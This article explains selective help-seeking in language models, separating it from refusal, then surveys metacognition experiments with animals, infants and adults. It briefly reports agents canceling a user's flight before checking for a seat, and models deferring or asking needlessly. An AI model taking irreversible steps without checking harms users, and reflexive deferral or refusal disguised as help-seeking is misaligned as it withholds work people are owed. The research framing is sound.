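# Training language models to ask for help selectively, and measuring it apart from refusal

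## What it means to ask for help selectively

Selective help-seeking means asking for help only on questions where the benefit justifies the money or time it takes, and handling the rest alone. Researchers study it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models produce fluent answers whether or not they have the facts. Many of them can now search the web, ask a larger model or message a person. A model that asks for help on every question wastes money and other people's time, while one that never asks keeps guessing when it could have found the answer.

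A language model given a question can answer it, ask for help, or abstain. A woman has the same three options when a tourist asks her the way to the post office. She can point the way from memory, check a map on her phone and then point, or say she doesn't know the area and walk on. The tourist gets directions whether she answers from memory or gets help from a map, but not if she abstains.

*MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) presents a method for training models to search only when they need to, and describes asking for help in general terms. The model sends a request to a helper, reads the helper's response and carries on. The helper can be a search tool, a stronger language model or a person.

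Asking for help selectively matters most when a model acts as well as talks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models that operate software on a user's behalf, describes a travel assistant told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Several leading models canceled first and only then discovered that no suitable seat existed, which left the user without a flight. Asking the user beforehand would have taken a minute. Human oversight of such systems depends in part on the system sending the right cases to a human. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well models assess their own performance, gives the example of a clinical system that should pass a case to a clinician when the evidence conflicts or key information is missing. If the system passed on every case, the clinician would gain nothing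 from it and would have less attention for the patients who need it.

### Who produces the final answer

"Help" covers several arrangements, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to look at who produces the answer that finally goes out.

| Kind of help | What the helper returns | Who produces the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Part of a solution, or a pointer toward one | The model |
| Search | Documents | The model |
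| Deferral | A finished answer | The helper |
| Escalation | A person's decision, or a fact that the task lacks | The person, or the model once it has the fact |

In Gul and colleagues' experiments, the helper is a search tool that returns three Wikipedia passages, and the model has to find the answer in them. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies deferral instead. Its models see a multiple-choice question with four possible answers and a fifth option to consult an expert. If a model picks the fifth option, the expert's answer becomes the final answer.

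*Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) classifies how students behave with an AI tutor. It puts asking for a hint after a real attempt at the good end of its scale and two kinds of failure at the other: demanding the full solution without trying, and struggling in silence when help is plainly necessary. Both failures have counterparts in language models.

Escalation is the least clearly defined of the four, because people use the word both for handing a task over and for stopping to ask someone a question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by who makes the decision. A system that defers gives the decision to someone else, whereas a system that asks for clarification seeks only information and still decides for itself. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) builds the same distinction into a test of medical diagnosis. A model can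 commit to a diagnosis, request one more piece of evidence about the patient, or transfer the case to a clinician. After requesting evidence, it must either diagnose or transfer.

If a tenant asks how many days' notice a landlord must give, the sensible reply is to ask where the tenant lives, because the rule differs from place to place. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives a model credit for asking when, as here, a missing fact changes the answer or the authority that governs it. It gives credit for abstaining only when the available context supports no useful claim, and even then the model should withhold the unsupported conclusion but need not refuse the whole conversation.

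The chance of a right answer after asking depends on the kind of help. When the model defers, that chance is the helper's accuracy. With a hint or a search, it is the model's own accuracy after reading what came back, which can be much lower than one would expect from the helper's quality. For example, a search tool may return the right page and the model may still misread it.

### The decision rule

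Let p be the chance that the model answers correctly on its own, a the chance that its final answer is correct if it asks for help, and c the penalty for asking. A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. Asking subtracts c from the score whether or not the help works.

The expected score of an action is the average it would earn over many questions of the same kind. Answering alone earns 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p:

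p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Asking works the same way with a in place of p, less the price:

a − (1 − a) − c = 2a − 1 − c

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. The best action is whichever of the three numbers is largest.

Suppose the model has a 0.8 chance of answering correctly with a helper, and asking deducts 0.2 from its score. Asking is then worth 1.6 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.4. Answering alone is worth 2p − 1, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7, so the model should ask when p is below 0.7. It should never abstain, because it can always ask, and abstaining is worth 0.

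If the penalty for asking rises to 0.7 and nothing else changes, asking is worth 1.6 − 1 − 0.7 = −0.1, which is always worse than abstaining. The model should therefore never ask, and should answer when p is above 0.5 and abstain when p is below 0.5. The model should switch between the two regimes at a penalty of 0.6, where asking and abstaining are worth the same.

It helps to follow a single question through both prices. Say the model has a 40% chance of getting it right alone.

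| Action | Expected score at price 0.2 | Expected score at price 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ask | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The model should ask when the penalty for asking is low and abstain when it is high. Its knowledge of the subject is the same in both columns, so p alone can't determine which action is right. Guessing has an expected score 0.6 points lower than asking when the penalty is low, and 0.2 points lower than abstaining when it is high. This loss is usually called regret, the expected score a model forgoes by not choosing the best available action.

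Rearranging the comparison between asking and answering shows that the model should ask when a − p is greater than c/2. Here a − p is how much help raises the chance of a correct answer. The penalty for asking, c, is halved because turning a wrong answer into a right one raises the score by two points, from −1 to +1.

Choosing between answering and abstaining is simpler because it doesn't involve the helper. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule with an adjustable threshold t, written τ in the paper. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − t. When t is 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so the model should answer only if it has better than an 85% chance of being right.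 Setting t to 0.5 and doubling every score gives the +1, −1, 0 scheme used here. To choose between answering and abstaining, a model needs to know its chance of being right and the penalty for error. To choose between answering and asking, it also needs to know how much the helper can add and how much the helper charges.

Other scoring schemes move the cutoffs without changing this. You et al. give 0 for a wrong answer instead of −1 and don't let the model abstain. In their task, the model should consult the expert when its own chance of being right is below the expert's accuracy minus the total penalty for consulting, which is a fixed penalty plus one for waiting. If the expert is 80% accurate and the total penalty is 0.2, the model should consult when its chance of being right is below 0.6, compared with 0.7 under the scheme above. They also include a waiting penalty of 1.5 points. With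 that penalty, a correct expert answer scores at most −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model scores 0, so the model always does better by answering itself, whatever its accuracy or the expert's.

Gul and colleagues give a correct answer a reward of 1, and multiply it by a factor below 1 if the model searches more than the question required. If the factor is one half, and another attempt at the same question has succeeded without searching, a correct answer after one search gets 0.5. If a is 0.8, the expected reward for searching is 0.4, so the model should answer alone when p is above 0.4. Searching adds no penalty to a wrong answer, which gets 0 either way. They prove that, for rewards of this type, the best possible policy answers from memory when its expected accuracy without help exceeds the highest expected reward it could get by searching.

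### Confidence and calibration

The rule takes p, the model's true chance of being right, as given, but no model has direct access to it. A model can only have an estimate of that chance, called its confidence. Some researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Others calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible responses. Terven and colleagues show the model a question with a candidate answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". You and colleagues take the largest of the probabilities the model gives to the four options in a multiple-choice question. Both groups then adjust the raw numbers using a separate set of questions with known answers.

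The adjustment aims at calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. After adjustment, the seven models in the main experiment of You and colleagues had errors between 0.018 and 0.059, which is an average gap of about two to six percentage points.

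Poor calibration does harm only when it puts the model's confidence on the wrong side of a cutoff. For the earlier helper, with a at 0.8 and a price of 0.2, the cutoff between asking and answering is 0.7. If the model's confidence on a question is 0.8 but its real chance of being right is 0.6, it answers, which is worth 0.2, when asking would have been worth 0.4. At a price of 0.7, the same overconfidence does no harm, because answering is right whenever the chance is above 0.5, and both 0.6 and 0.8 are.

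Good calibration isn't enough either. Lin and colleagues point out that a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated. If a model would get fifty of a hundred questions right, a confidence of 0.5 on every question is accurate overall but useless for picking out the ones that need help. With the 0.2-point penalty for asking, a model following the rule asks on all hundred, for an expected total of 40 points. Suppose instead that its confidence is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, again with perfect calibration. It then answers the first fifty alone, for an expected 0.8 points each, and asks on the other fifty, for 0.4 each, which brings the expected total to 60. Selective help-seeking therefore needs both good calibration and good sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Liu, Gani and colleagues accordingly treat the two separately.

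### Why confidence alone cannot settle it

So far a has been the same for every question, which is almost never true. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of two questions correctly on its own, and searching carries a penalty of 0.2. One question asks for the date of an obscure battle, and an encyclopedia entry would raise the chance of a right answer to 0.95. The other asks what a private individual meant by a remark in a letter, and a search would raise the chance only to 0.45. The expected score from searching is 0.7 for the battle and −0.3 for the letter, and the expected score from guessing is −0.2 for both. So the model should search for the battle and abstain on the letter, even though its confidence and the search penalty are the same for both. Help can even lower accuracy, if a model that would have been right reads a misleading page and changes its answer.

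Lin and colleagues make the same point about agents, models that work through a task in many steps. Two agents may be equally likely to fail even though one needs only the answer to a quick question and the other is beyond rescue. The statistical theory of deferral builds in this distinction by comparing the model's expected loss with the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking.

The right helper also depends on why the model is unsure. If a request is ambiguous because several towns are called Springfield, a search can't reveal which one the user meant, but the user can easily answer. If the model lacks a fact, such as the town's population, the user probably doesn't know it either, so a search is more likely to help. A single confidence score can be equally low in both cases, so the model can't use it alone to choose between asking the user and searching.

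All this makes *a* harder to estimate than *p* in ordinary use. In the experiments of You and colleagues, the prompt includes the expert's accuracy. A model using web search isn't told how accurate the search is, either overall or on the question at hand, so it has to estimate this from the kind of question and its past experience with the tool.

### When a help request is really a refusal

Selective help-seeking is hard to measure in a test that offers only two actions, answering and asking, because asking is the only way to avoid answering. If a model asks mostly on the questions it would have got wrong, its requests may depend on what the helper can add and the penalty for asking. They may instead depend only on a low chance of being right, in which case they are effectively refusals, and the model would have chosen a "skip" option on the same questions.

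A model that follows the decision rule and one that is merely cautious can make identical choices. When a is 0.8 and the penalty for asking is 0.2, the first model asks whenever p is below 0.7. The second makes the same requests if it avoids every question below 0.7 by whatever means the test allows. An experimenter can distinguish the two only by changing the helper or the penalty, or by adding a separate way to decline.

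Several published methods treat asking for help and refusing as the same action, sometimes for good reasons. AgentAbstain counts either an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as a successful abstention, which suits its purpose of testing whether an agent holds back from a harmful step. An agent can't do well by refusing everything, because each task on which it should hold back is paired with one that it should carry out, and the main score counts only the pairs where it gets both right. But on the tasks where it should hold back, a flat refusal counts for as much as a request for the one detail that would have let the agent finish the job. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a special action that stops it mid-answer and triggers a fallback, "deferral or refusal", with one fixed reward for both. A fixed reward makes sense for a refusal, which is worth the same on every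 question, but the value of a deferral depends on how well the helper would do on that question.

Gul and colleagues deliberately merge asking for help with abstaining. They train a model to search selectively, then remove the search tool and treat every attempted search as an abstention. They claim that searching can stand in for abstaining if the penalty on searches is appropriate, and the decision rule shows how much depends on the size of that penalty. Under the +1, −1, 0 scoring, a model choosing only between answering and asking should ask when p is below a − c/2, whereas it should abstain when p is below 0.5. The two cutoffs coincide only when the penalty c is 2a − 1, which is 0.6 for a helper with a at 0.8. If the penalty is smaller than that, the model will rightly ask on some questions that it would probably have answered correctly. For example, when p is 0.65 and the penalty is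 0.2, asking is the best action while the tool is available. Once the tool is gone, counting the request as an abstention discards an answer with an expected score of 0.3.

Yang and Wu argue that a medical test that lets a model only decide or abstain lumps together the patient for whom one more piece of evidence might settle the matter and the patient who needs a clinician now. Their three-way test separates the two by letting the model request more evidence, but a model can make that request even when there is no more evidence to get. In 50 of their cases, the model already had everything in the patient's record. A Qwen model still asked for more in 25 of them, although it could have handed the patient to a clinician. These requests weren't unreasonable in themselves, because the prompt didn't indicate that the record was exhausted. But with the same evidence and instructions, the study's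 Gemini model asked in only 3 cases and its GPT model in 1.

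## Animals that could decline a test or ask for a hint

Long before language models existed, psychologists had to distinguish asking from refusing in animals that could not speak. They call the topic metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, and divide it into monitoring and control. A driver who notices that she has forgotten which exit to take is monitoring her memory. If she then pulls over to look at the map, she is using what she noticed to control what she does next. Early tests let an animal skip a trial that it was likely to fail. Later ones gave it a way to find out the answer, sometimes with a penalty for doing so.

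### Declining a hard trial

In 1995 David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment in which a dolphin classified tones as high or low. A right answer earned a reward and a wrong one brought a penalty. The dolphin could also choose a third response, which skipped the trial without reward or penalty. It tended to skip the tones near the boundary between high and low, which were the hardest to classify. Rhesus monkeys did much the same in similar tasks.

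Skipping a trial is an abstention, but here it is weak evidence that the dolphin knew it was unsure. The pitch of a tone is a surface cue, a feature of the question that indicates difficulty, so an animal can respond to it without assessing its own knowledge. An animal could learn to press one key for low tones, another for high tones and the skip key for medium ones, treating "medium" as a third category.

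Memory tests are less open to this explanation, because the difficulty comes from what the animal has forgotten, not from how the stimulus looks or sounds. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes a memory test that Smith's group ran with two nine-year-old rhesus monkeys. The monkeys saw a series of images and then a single image, and had to indicate whether the single image had been in the series by responding "there", "not there" or "don't know".

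Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, moved the decision to before the test appeared. Two male rhesus monkeys each saw a picture, followed by a delay. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey could then choose to take a memory test or decline it. The test showed four pictures, and touching the one it had seen earlier earned the monkey a food it liked. Declining always earned a less attractive food. The remaining third were forced trials, on which the monkey had to take the test.

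The forced trials measure how good the monkey's memory is when it can't decline a test. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and always gets those right. On the other 40% it guesses among four pictures and is right a quarter of the time. It will score 70% on forced trials. Its score on the tests it chooses to take depends on which ones it declines.

| What the monkey declines | Share of tests taken | Accuracy on forced trials | Accuracy on chosen trials |
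|---|---|---|---|
| One trial in five, at random | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Half of the trials on which it has forgotten | 80% | 70% | 81% |
| Every trial on which it has forgotten | 60% | 70% | 100% |

A monkey that declines at random and one that declines half of its forgotten trials both turn down a fifth of the tests. Counting refusals can't tell them apart, but comparing accuracy on chosen and forced trials can. (The same comparison works for a language model, which an experimenter can likewise make answer every question.)

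Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on those they were forced to take. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a 2020 study of an arctic fox, reports that as the delay grew, the monkeys' accuracy fell and they declined more often, but when they had the choice, they still did well on the long-delay tests they took. This helps rule out the possibility that they had only learned to decline after a long wait. A monkey that did only that would decline long-delay tests regardless of what it remembered, so it would do no better on the ones it took than on forced tests at the same delay.

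Pigeons did worse at this, but their rewards were countable pellets, so we can calculate when they should have declined. *Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads* (Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita, 2019) reviews two of these experiments. Inman and Shettleworth gave six pellets for a correct choice, none for a wrong one and three for declining, so a pigeon should decline when its chance of being right is below 50%. The birds declined more often after long delays if the option to decline appeared together with the test pictures, but not if it came before them. Sutton and Shettleworth gave twelve, zero and five pellets, which puts the cutoff at about 42%. They first checked that their pigeons preferred a gamble on twelve pellets to a sure five when the odds were good, and the sure five when the odds were poor. The same birds still failed to decline the long-delay tests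 in advance. They could evidently weigh a gamble when the experimenters set the odds, so the difficulty seems to lie in judging the odds from their own memory.

### Looking before reaching

An animal that declines a test gets a smaller reward but does not learn the answer. In 2001, Call and Carpenter published a test that let subjects look for the information they lacked. An experimenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The subject got whatever was in the tube it picked, but it could first bend down and look through the tubes. Chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children tended to look first when they had not seen the food go in, and to reach straight for it when they had.

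In their review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) point out that the pattern didn't hold for every animal. Three of Call and Carpenter's six chimpanzees looked far more than they needed to, and one of the three orangutans also searched when it didn't need to.

Hampton, Zivin and Murray ran the test on rhesus monkeys in 2004. According to *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (2023), they put food in a random one of four tubes and allowed a single choice per trial. A monkey that did not see the food being hidden has a one-in-four chance of picking the right tube, and bending down to look makes it almost certain to succeed, so the help raises its chance by about 0.75. The same help adds close to nothing for a monkey that saw the hiding, because it is nearly certain already. Bending down takes the same effort in both cases.

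Making it harder to look should reduce unnecessary looks first. Subias and colleagues report that when looking took more effort, great apes looked unnecessarily much less often but kept checking when they hadn't seen the food. Apes that could use sound to find food also looked less when the experimenter shook the tube and the food rattled. These results count against the idea that apes just search until they spot food and then grab it.

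Tufted capuchins, a South American monkey, were much less discriminating. In one experiment they looked into transparent tubes, where the food was already visible, and into bent opaque ones, where they couldn't have seen it. When looking took more effort, they looked less often, whether or not they had watched the food being hidden. Looking into a bent tube is like asking for help that can't add anything, so an animal that does it is not weighing the benefit of help.

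Even apes do not search with perfect efficiency. If they find two of three tubes empty, the food must be in the third, but they rarely choose it without looking. They also sometimes check after watching the food go in, and do so more often when the food is better. Call has compared this to a traveler who knows where the passport is but feels for it anyway. By the decision rule, checking is sensible if the traveler is slightly uncertain, losing the passport would be serious, and the check takes only a second.

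In *Language-Trained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Name What They Have Seen* (2013), Beran, Smith and Perdue studied behavior closer to asking for a fact than looking for food is. Three chimpanzees had to name a hidden food to get it. They could name it at once or check the container first, and they were more likely to check when they had no way of knowing what was inside. In *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, three chimpanzees that had not seen where food was hidden fetched a tool that could reveal the location, returned the tool once they had found the food, and then indicated the place. When they had seen the food being hidden, they generally responded straight away.

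Laboratory monkeys usually get a lot of training before such tests, so the training may have produced the behavior. Rosati and Santos avoided this problem in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* by giving 120 free-ranging monkeys one trial each, so none could have learned the behavior during the experiment. In the two-tube version, the tubes lay on the ground in a V pointing toward the monkey, which could see into both from a gap at the point. Monkeys that had watched the food go in tended to walk straight to the right tube, while those whose view the experimenter had blocked tended to go to the gap and look first.

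In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024), Subias and colleagues also studied how effort affects looking, this time in free-ranging monkeys. Some monkeys looked less when they did not need to and looking took more effort, and others looked more when the food was better. Only one did both, and the group as a whole did not show the combined pattern. The monkeys' looking depended clearly on whether they knew where the food was, but much less reliably on the effort required and the quality of the food.

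### Paying for a hint

*Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006) describes the animal experiment closest to a language model's help request. Two male rhesus monkeys had to touch four pictures on a screen in a fixed, arbitrary order. The pictures changed places from trial to trial, so the monkeys had to learn the order of the pictures rather than a path across the screen. An error led to a timeout. A monkey guessing at random, without touching any picture twice, would get the whole sequence right about once in 24 attempts.

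On half of the trials, the monkey could request a hint by touching an icon at the side of the screen. A blinking border then appeared around the next correct picture, but the monkey still had to touch that picture and complete the rest of the sequence. It earned an M&M if it finished without a hint, or a banana-flavored pellet, which it liked less, if it had used one or more. A red circle on the screen showed that the M&M was still available, and disappeared at the first hint request. Further hints on the same trial did not change the reward.

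The other half of the trials offered no hint. These served as forced trials, measuring how well the monkey knew the sequence when it could not ask for one. Each set of pictures lasted four sessions, over which accuracy without hints rose and hint requests steadily fell. The monkeys also asked for hints more often on new lists than on familiar ones. Iwasaki and colleagues describe the negative correlation between requests and accuracy as strong.

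The result is good evidence that the monkeys asked when help was useful to them, but it doesn't show that they stopped asking at the right moment. That moment depends on how much a monkey valued a pellet relative to an M&M, and the rewards tell us only that the monkeys preferred the M&M. If a hint guaranteed success, a monkey should ask until its unaided accuracy reached 50% if a pellet were worth half an M&M to it, or 90% if a pellet were worth nine tenths. A monkey that simply asked for help whenever the pictures looked new would also show much the same decline, without any sense of whether it knew their order.

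Iwasaki and colleagues adapted the task for pigeons, using three items instead of four and making the penalty for a hint easier to calculate. A correct sequence always earned food if the bird completed it without a hint, but with a hint it earned food at rates the experimenters set between 50% and 100%. If a hint always leads to a correct sequence and 60% of those earn food, the bird should ask for one when its accuracy without a hint is below 60%. Gul and colleagues' reward for search in language models has the same form.

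Two of the four pigeons in that study, published in 2013, asked for hints more often in early sessions than in the final ones, and less often as their accuracy on the no-hint trials rose. The other two showed no such pattern. Iwasaki and colleagues suspect that pigeons do better on this task than in the declining tests because the sequence stays the same from trial to trial, while the declining tests take up much of their working memory with a new picture to remember on every trial.

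Hints can also interfere with learning, a drawback that no reward schedule includes. In a separate experiment, Kornell and Terrace trained two rhesus monkeys on picture sequences for three days, with hints for some sequences and none for others, and tested them on the fourth day without hints. The hints raised accuracy during training. On the fourth day, accuracy stayed high on the sequences the monkeys had practiced unaided, but it dropped to the level of a brand-new list on those they had practiced with hints, so they had learned almost nothing from the hinted trials.

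### Could simple learning explain the results?

The main objection to these experiments is that ordinary learning from rewards could produce the same behavior. In 2012, Le Pelley argued that simple reinforcement learning explains monkeys' uncertainty responses. An animal classifying tones will have been wrong on many medium ones and waited through a timeout each time. Skipping avoids the timeout, so the animal could gradually learn to skip medium tones without being aware that it is unsure.

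Memory tests also contain surface cues. Large-billed crows declined more tests after long delays than after short ones, but they may have been responding to the delay itself and not to a fading memory. Adams and Santi's pigeons came to do the same only after prolonged training, during which they could have learned that declining was more rewarding after a long delay.

Hampton has described another possibility, called response competition, that applies even without such a cue. Suppose a monkey sees four pictures and a hint icon, and feels no strong urge to touch any of the pictures. It presses the hint icon because nothing else on the screen is competing for its attention. For the same reason, a monkey with no urge to reach anywhere in particular would look for food in a tube. Response competition could also explain the results of Kornell and colleagues' hint task and the first pigeon study,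 since both showed the hint icon alongside the pictures. Subias and colleagues raise the same objection to Rosati and Santos, whose use of one trial per monkey rules out learning during the experiment but not response competition.

One reply is to break the link between a particular stimulus and its reward. Couchman and colleagues did this with humans and monkeys in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010). The subjects completed a block of trials without feedback, then received the block's rewards and penalties together in a different order, so a monkey couldn't tell which answer had earned which result. The monkeys also moved between different kinds of task, so a habit from one would help little in the next. Both species still declined the hardest trials.

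Several other replies rely on transfer to new tasks. Before their hint experiment, Kornell and colleagues trained monkeys to bet on their own answers when judging line length, number of items and circle size. They then tested the monkeys' memory. Each monkey saw six pictures in sequence, picked the one that reappeared among nine, and placed a bet before learning whether it was right. A high bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a low bet always earned one. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food. A high bet earns more on average only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. On the first day of the new task, the monkeys already bet high more often after correct answers than after wrong ones. They can't have learned to avoid particular pictures by then, and because they bet after answering, the bet didn't compete with the answer.

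Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, gave six monkeys a series of generalization tests designed so that no single learned association could explain success on all of them. The monkeys were more accurate when they had the option to decline. Washburn and colleagues interfered with memory directly, using magnetic pulses to disrupt a monkey's brain activity. The monkey still declined appropriately, although it could not have learned from the screen that its memory was worse. The result is striking, but it comes from a single animal.

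The most direct way to address response competition is to have the animal decide before the test appears, as Hampton did in 2001. Its choice then can't be a result of the pictures on the screen failing to attract a touch. Iwasaki and colleagues made the same change to the pigeon task in a 2018 study. A colored start icon told the bird whether a familiar or a new list was coming, and the bird chose a trial with or without hints before seeing the list. Two of four pigeons chose hints significantly more often before new lists, and one of them did so from the earliest test sessions.

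This rules out competition from the list items, but the start icon is also a surface cue. During training, one color came before lists the bird knew well and the other before lists it didn't, so the colors probably predicted different rates of failure. Iwasaki and colleagues argue that a learned pairing is unlikely because the birds had never seen the start icons and the hint icons together in training. This is fairly convincing for the bird that chose well from the start, though the researchers accept that other explanations remain.

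Experimenters have varied the food in the tube tests. If an animal looks only because its urge to reach is weak, better food should strengthen that urge and reduce looking. Better food did not reduce looking in apes or macaques, and Call's apes looked unnecessarily more often when the food was better. To test whether the animals simply enjoy seeing good food, Subias and colleagues gave Japanese macaques a single tube that the monkeys knew was full. The macaques looked into it, and did so more for better food. But the monkeys that had looked unnecessarily most often with four tubes looked least with one, so the pleasure of looking can't be the whole explanation.

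### What remains disputed

Subias and colleagues describe a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Researchers still disagree about whether to call this metacognition. Carruthers and his co-authors hold that an animal may be judging how risky a choice is, or reacting to curiosity or anxiety, without representing its own ignorance. Perner distinguishes being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain, and it is hard to think of a behavior that would show which of these is true of an animal.

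When experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys, the monkeys became worse at judging their performance but no less accurate in the task itself. This is some evidence that the brain judges an answer separately from producing it, but it doesn't show that the monkeys are aware of their confidence.

In deciding when to ask for help, the source of an animal's confidence matters more than its awareness. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, distinguishes public signals, which an observer could also detect, from private ones such as the strength of a memory, and monkeys use both. In one experiment they were more confident about high-contrast images than low-contrast ones, although contrast didn't affect their accuracy. People make similar mistakes, so relying on a surface cue doesn't prove that an animal has no access to its own knowledge. But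 the animal will ask for help at the wrong times once the cue stops predicting difficulty.

It is also unclear which species have this ability. Capuchins rarely used a "don't know" response in most experiments, but they used it somewhat more, and on appropriate trials, when Beran and colleagues changed the rewards to make errors riskier. Their earlier reluctance may partly reflect a willingness to take risks. Lemurs showed no sign of the ability in the one study that tested them, and many of the positive results for other species are based on only two to six animals.

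None of these designs offered an animal both a hint and a way to decline on the same trial. The monkeys in the hint task had to finish the sequence after asking, so asking for a hint was not a way to refuse the test. But we don't know how often they would have skipped the test for a guaranteed pellet instead of asking for a hint. A later game for language models, based on these experiments, had the same ambiguity.

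## How people choose between answering, asking and staying silent

Psychologists in Israel and Germany gave people a choice that no one gave the monkeys, letting them answer, ask for help or decline on the same question. The questions tested general knowledge, such as "In what year was the first Nobel Prize awarded?" Participants first answered with a range of a set width and rated the chance that it contained the right value. They then chose among these three options.

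One group could submit the answer or ask for help. Another could submit it or respond "I don't know", and a third had all three options. A fourth had only forced trials, in which people had to submit their answer. The first experiment, with 54 students, used only the first two groups. Three later experiments, which recruited 100, 203 and 251 people, used all four.

Participants earned two points for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and scored zero for "I don't know". They lost one point for asking for help. The help was usually a multiple-choice version of the question, with four ranges as options. In the last experiment, it was an answer supposedly given by an earlier participant who had done better than 80% of the others.

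### Different levels of confidence for asking and declining

People asked for help or declined to answer when their confidence was low. When they could answer, ask or decline, they were typically most confident in the answers they submitted, less confident where they asked for help, and least confident where they responded "I don't know".

Confidence also predicted declining much better than it predicted asking. The researchers correlated each person's confidence with their choices. A correlation of −1 means that the person always used an option below some level of confidence and never above it. "I don't know" responses came close to this, while the correlations for help requests were between about −0.15 and −0.70. (In the first experiment, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.)

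The researchers concluded that people ask for reasons other than getting the current question right, such as curiosity or wanting to check their memory. People may also avoid asking to save time or to feel independent. These explanations are plausible, but the scoring alone could produce much the same pattern. The example below uses made-up chances of being right for three people and shows the expected points for each choice.

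| What the person knows | Chance alone | Chance with four ranges | Submit | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 25% | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0 |
| The rough period | 40% | 90% | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Almost the exact year | 90% | 95% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

A person who only wanted points would decline when they knew nothing, because four ranges are of little use without any idea which is right, and would ask when they remembered the rough period. They would therefore ask at middling confidence and decline at low confidence, so the correlation between confidence and asking would be weak even if they judged their own knowledge perfectly.

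The last experiment addressed this by offering another person's answer, which can help someone who knows nothing. Participants' requests for help still followed their confidence less closely than their "I don't know" responses did. They also declined more often than they asked, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. Asking is better than declining only if the other person is right more than 75% of the time, and the instructions told participants only how that person ranked. Someone can outscore 80% of people on hard questions and still get many of them wrong.

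The group that could ask but not decline is more informative. If the earlier participant's answers are equally reliable on every question, people do best to ask whenever their own confidence is below a fixed level and answer otherwise. People didn't follow this strategy closely. Either they had other motives, or they thought the earlier participant would know some topics better than others.

We can also use the four groups to test whether help requests are really refusals. If they are, adding an "I don't know" button should reduce them. In two of the three experiments with all four groups, people asked for help about as often with the button as without it, but responded "I don't know" less often when help was also available. In the third, people used each option less when they had both. So most of these requests don't seem to have been refusals, though some may have been.

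Being able to decline made the submitted answers more accurate in all three of these experiments, but only the last showed a clear improvement from being able to ask. None of the three measured how much people benefited from help on the questions they had asked about, because the help phase presented five random questions instead.

### Infants who could turn to a parent

People can ask for help before they can describe their own uncertainty. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) tested eighty 20-month-olds. The infants had to remember which of two boxes hid a toy and point to it after 3 to 12 seconds. On some trials a curtain blocked their view of the hiding, so they could only guess.

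Half of the infants first learned that they could get help by looking at their parent, who would push the right box forward. The other half had the same number of practice trials, but their parents did not respond. In the test, infants who could ask were right on 66% of the trials where they pointed, compared with 56% for the others. As a share of all trials, the infants who could ask made fewer errors and gave about as many correct answers.

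If the infants had asked at random, both shares would have fallen. They also asked more often after longer delays and when they hadn't seen the hiding. Infants in the other group sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones, which makes it less likely that infants simply look at a parent whenever no answer comes to mind.

The improvement is larger than one would expect if infants simply asked for help when they noticed they had forgotten the toy's location. An infant who has forgotten still has a 50% chance of pointing to the right box, so asking should replace some lucky guesses as well as errors. Suppose infants without help remember the location on 12 trials in 100 and guess on the other 88, for 56 right answers. If they asked on 15 of those 88 trials instead of guessing, they would get about 48 of the remaining 85 right, or 57%. To reach 66%,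 they must have asked mainly when they would have pointed to the wrong box, or the groups must have differed in some other way. Chance may also have contributed, since no infant had more than two trials at any level of difficulty.

Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask never did, and their accuracy was 56%, the same as in the group without help. They may have been confident, or may not have understood that help was available. Asking carried no penalty and the help was always correct, so under the decision rule every infant should have asked whenever they had any doubt, but only two asked on every trial.

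### Confidence with accuracy held equal

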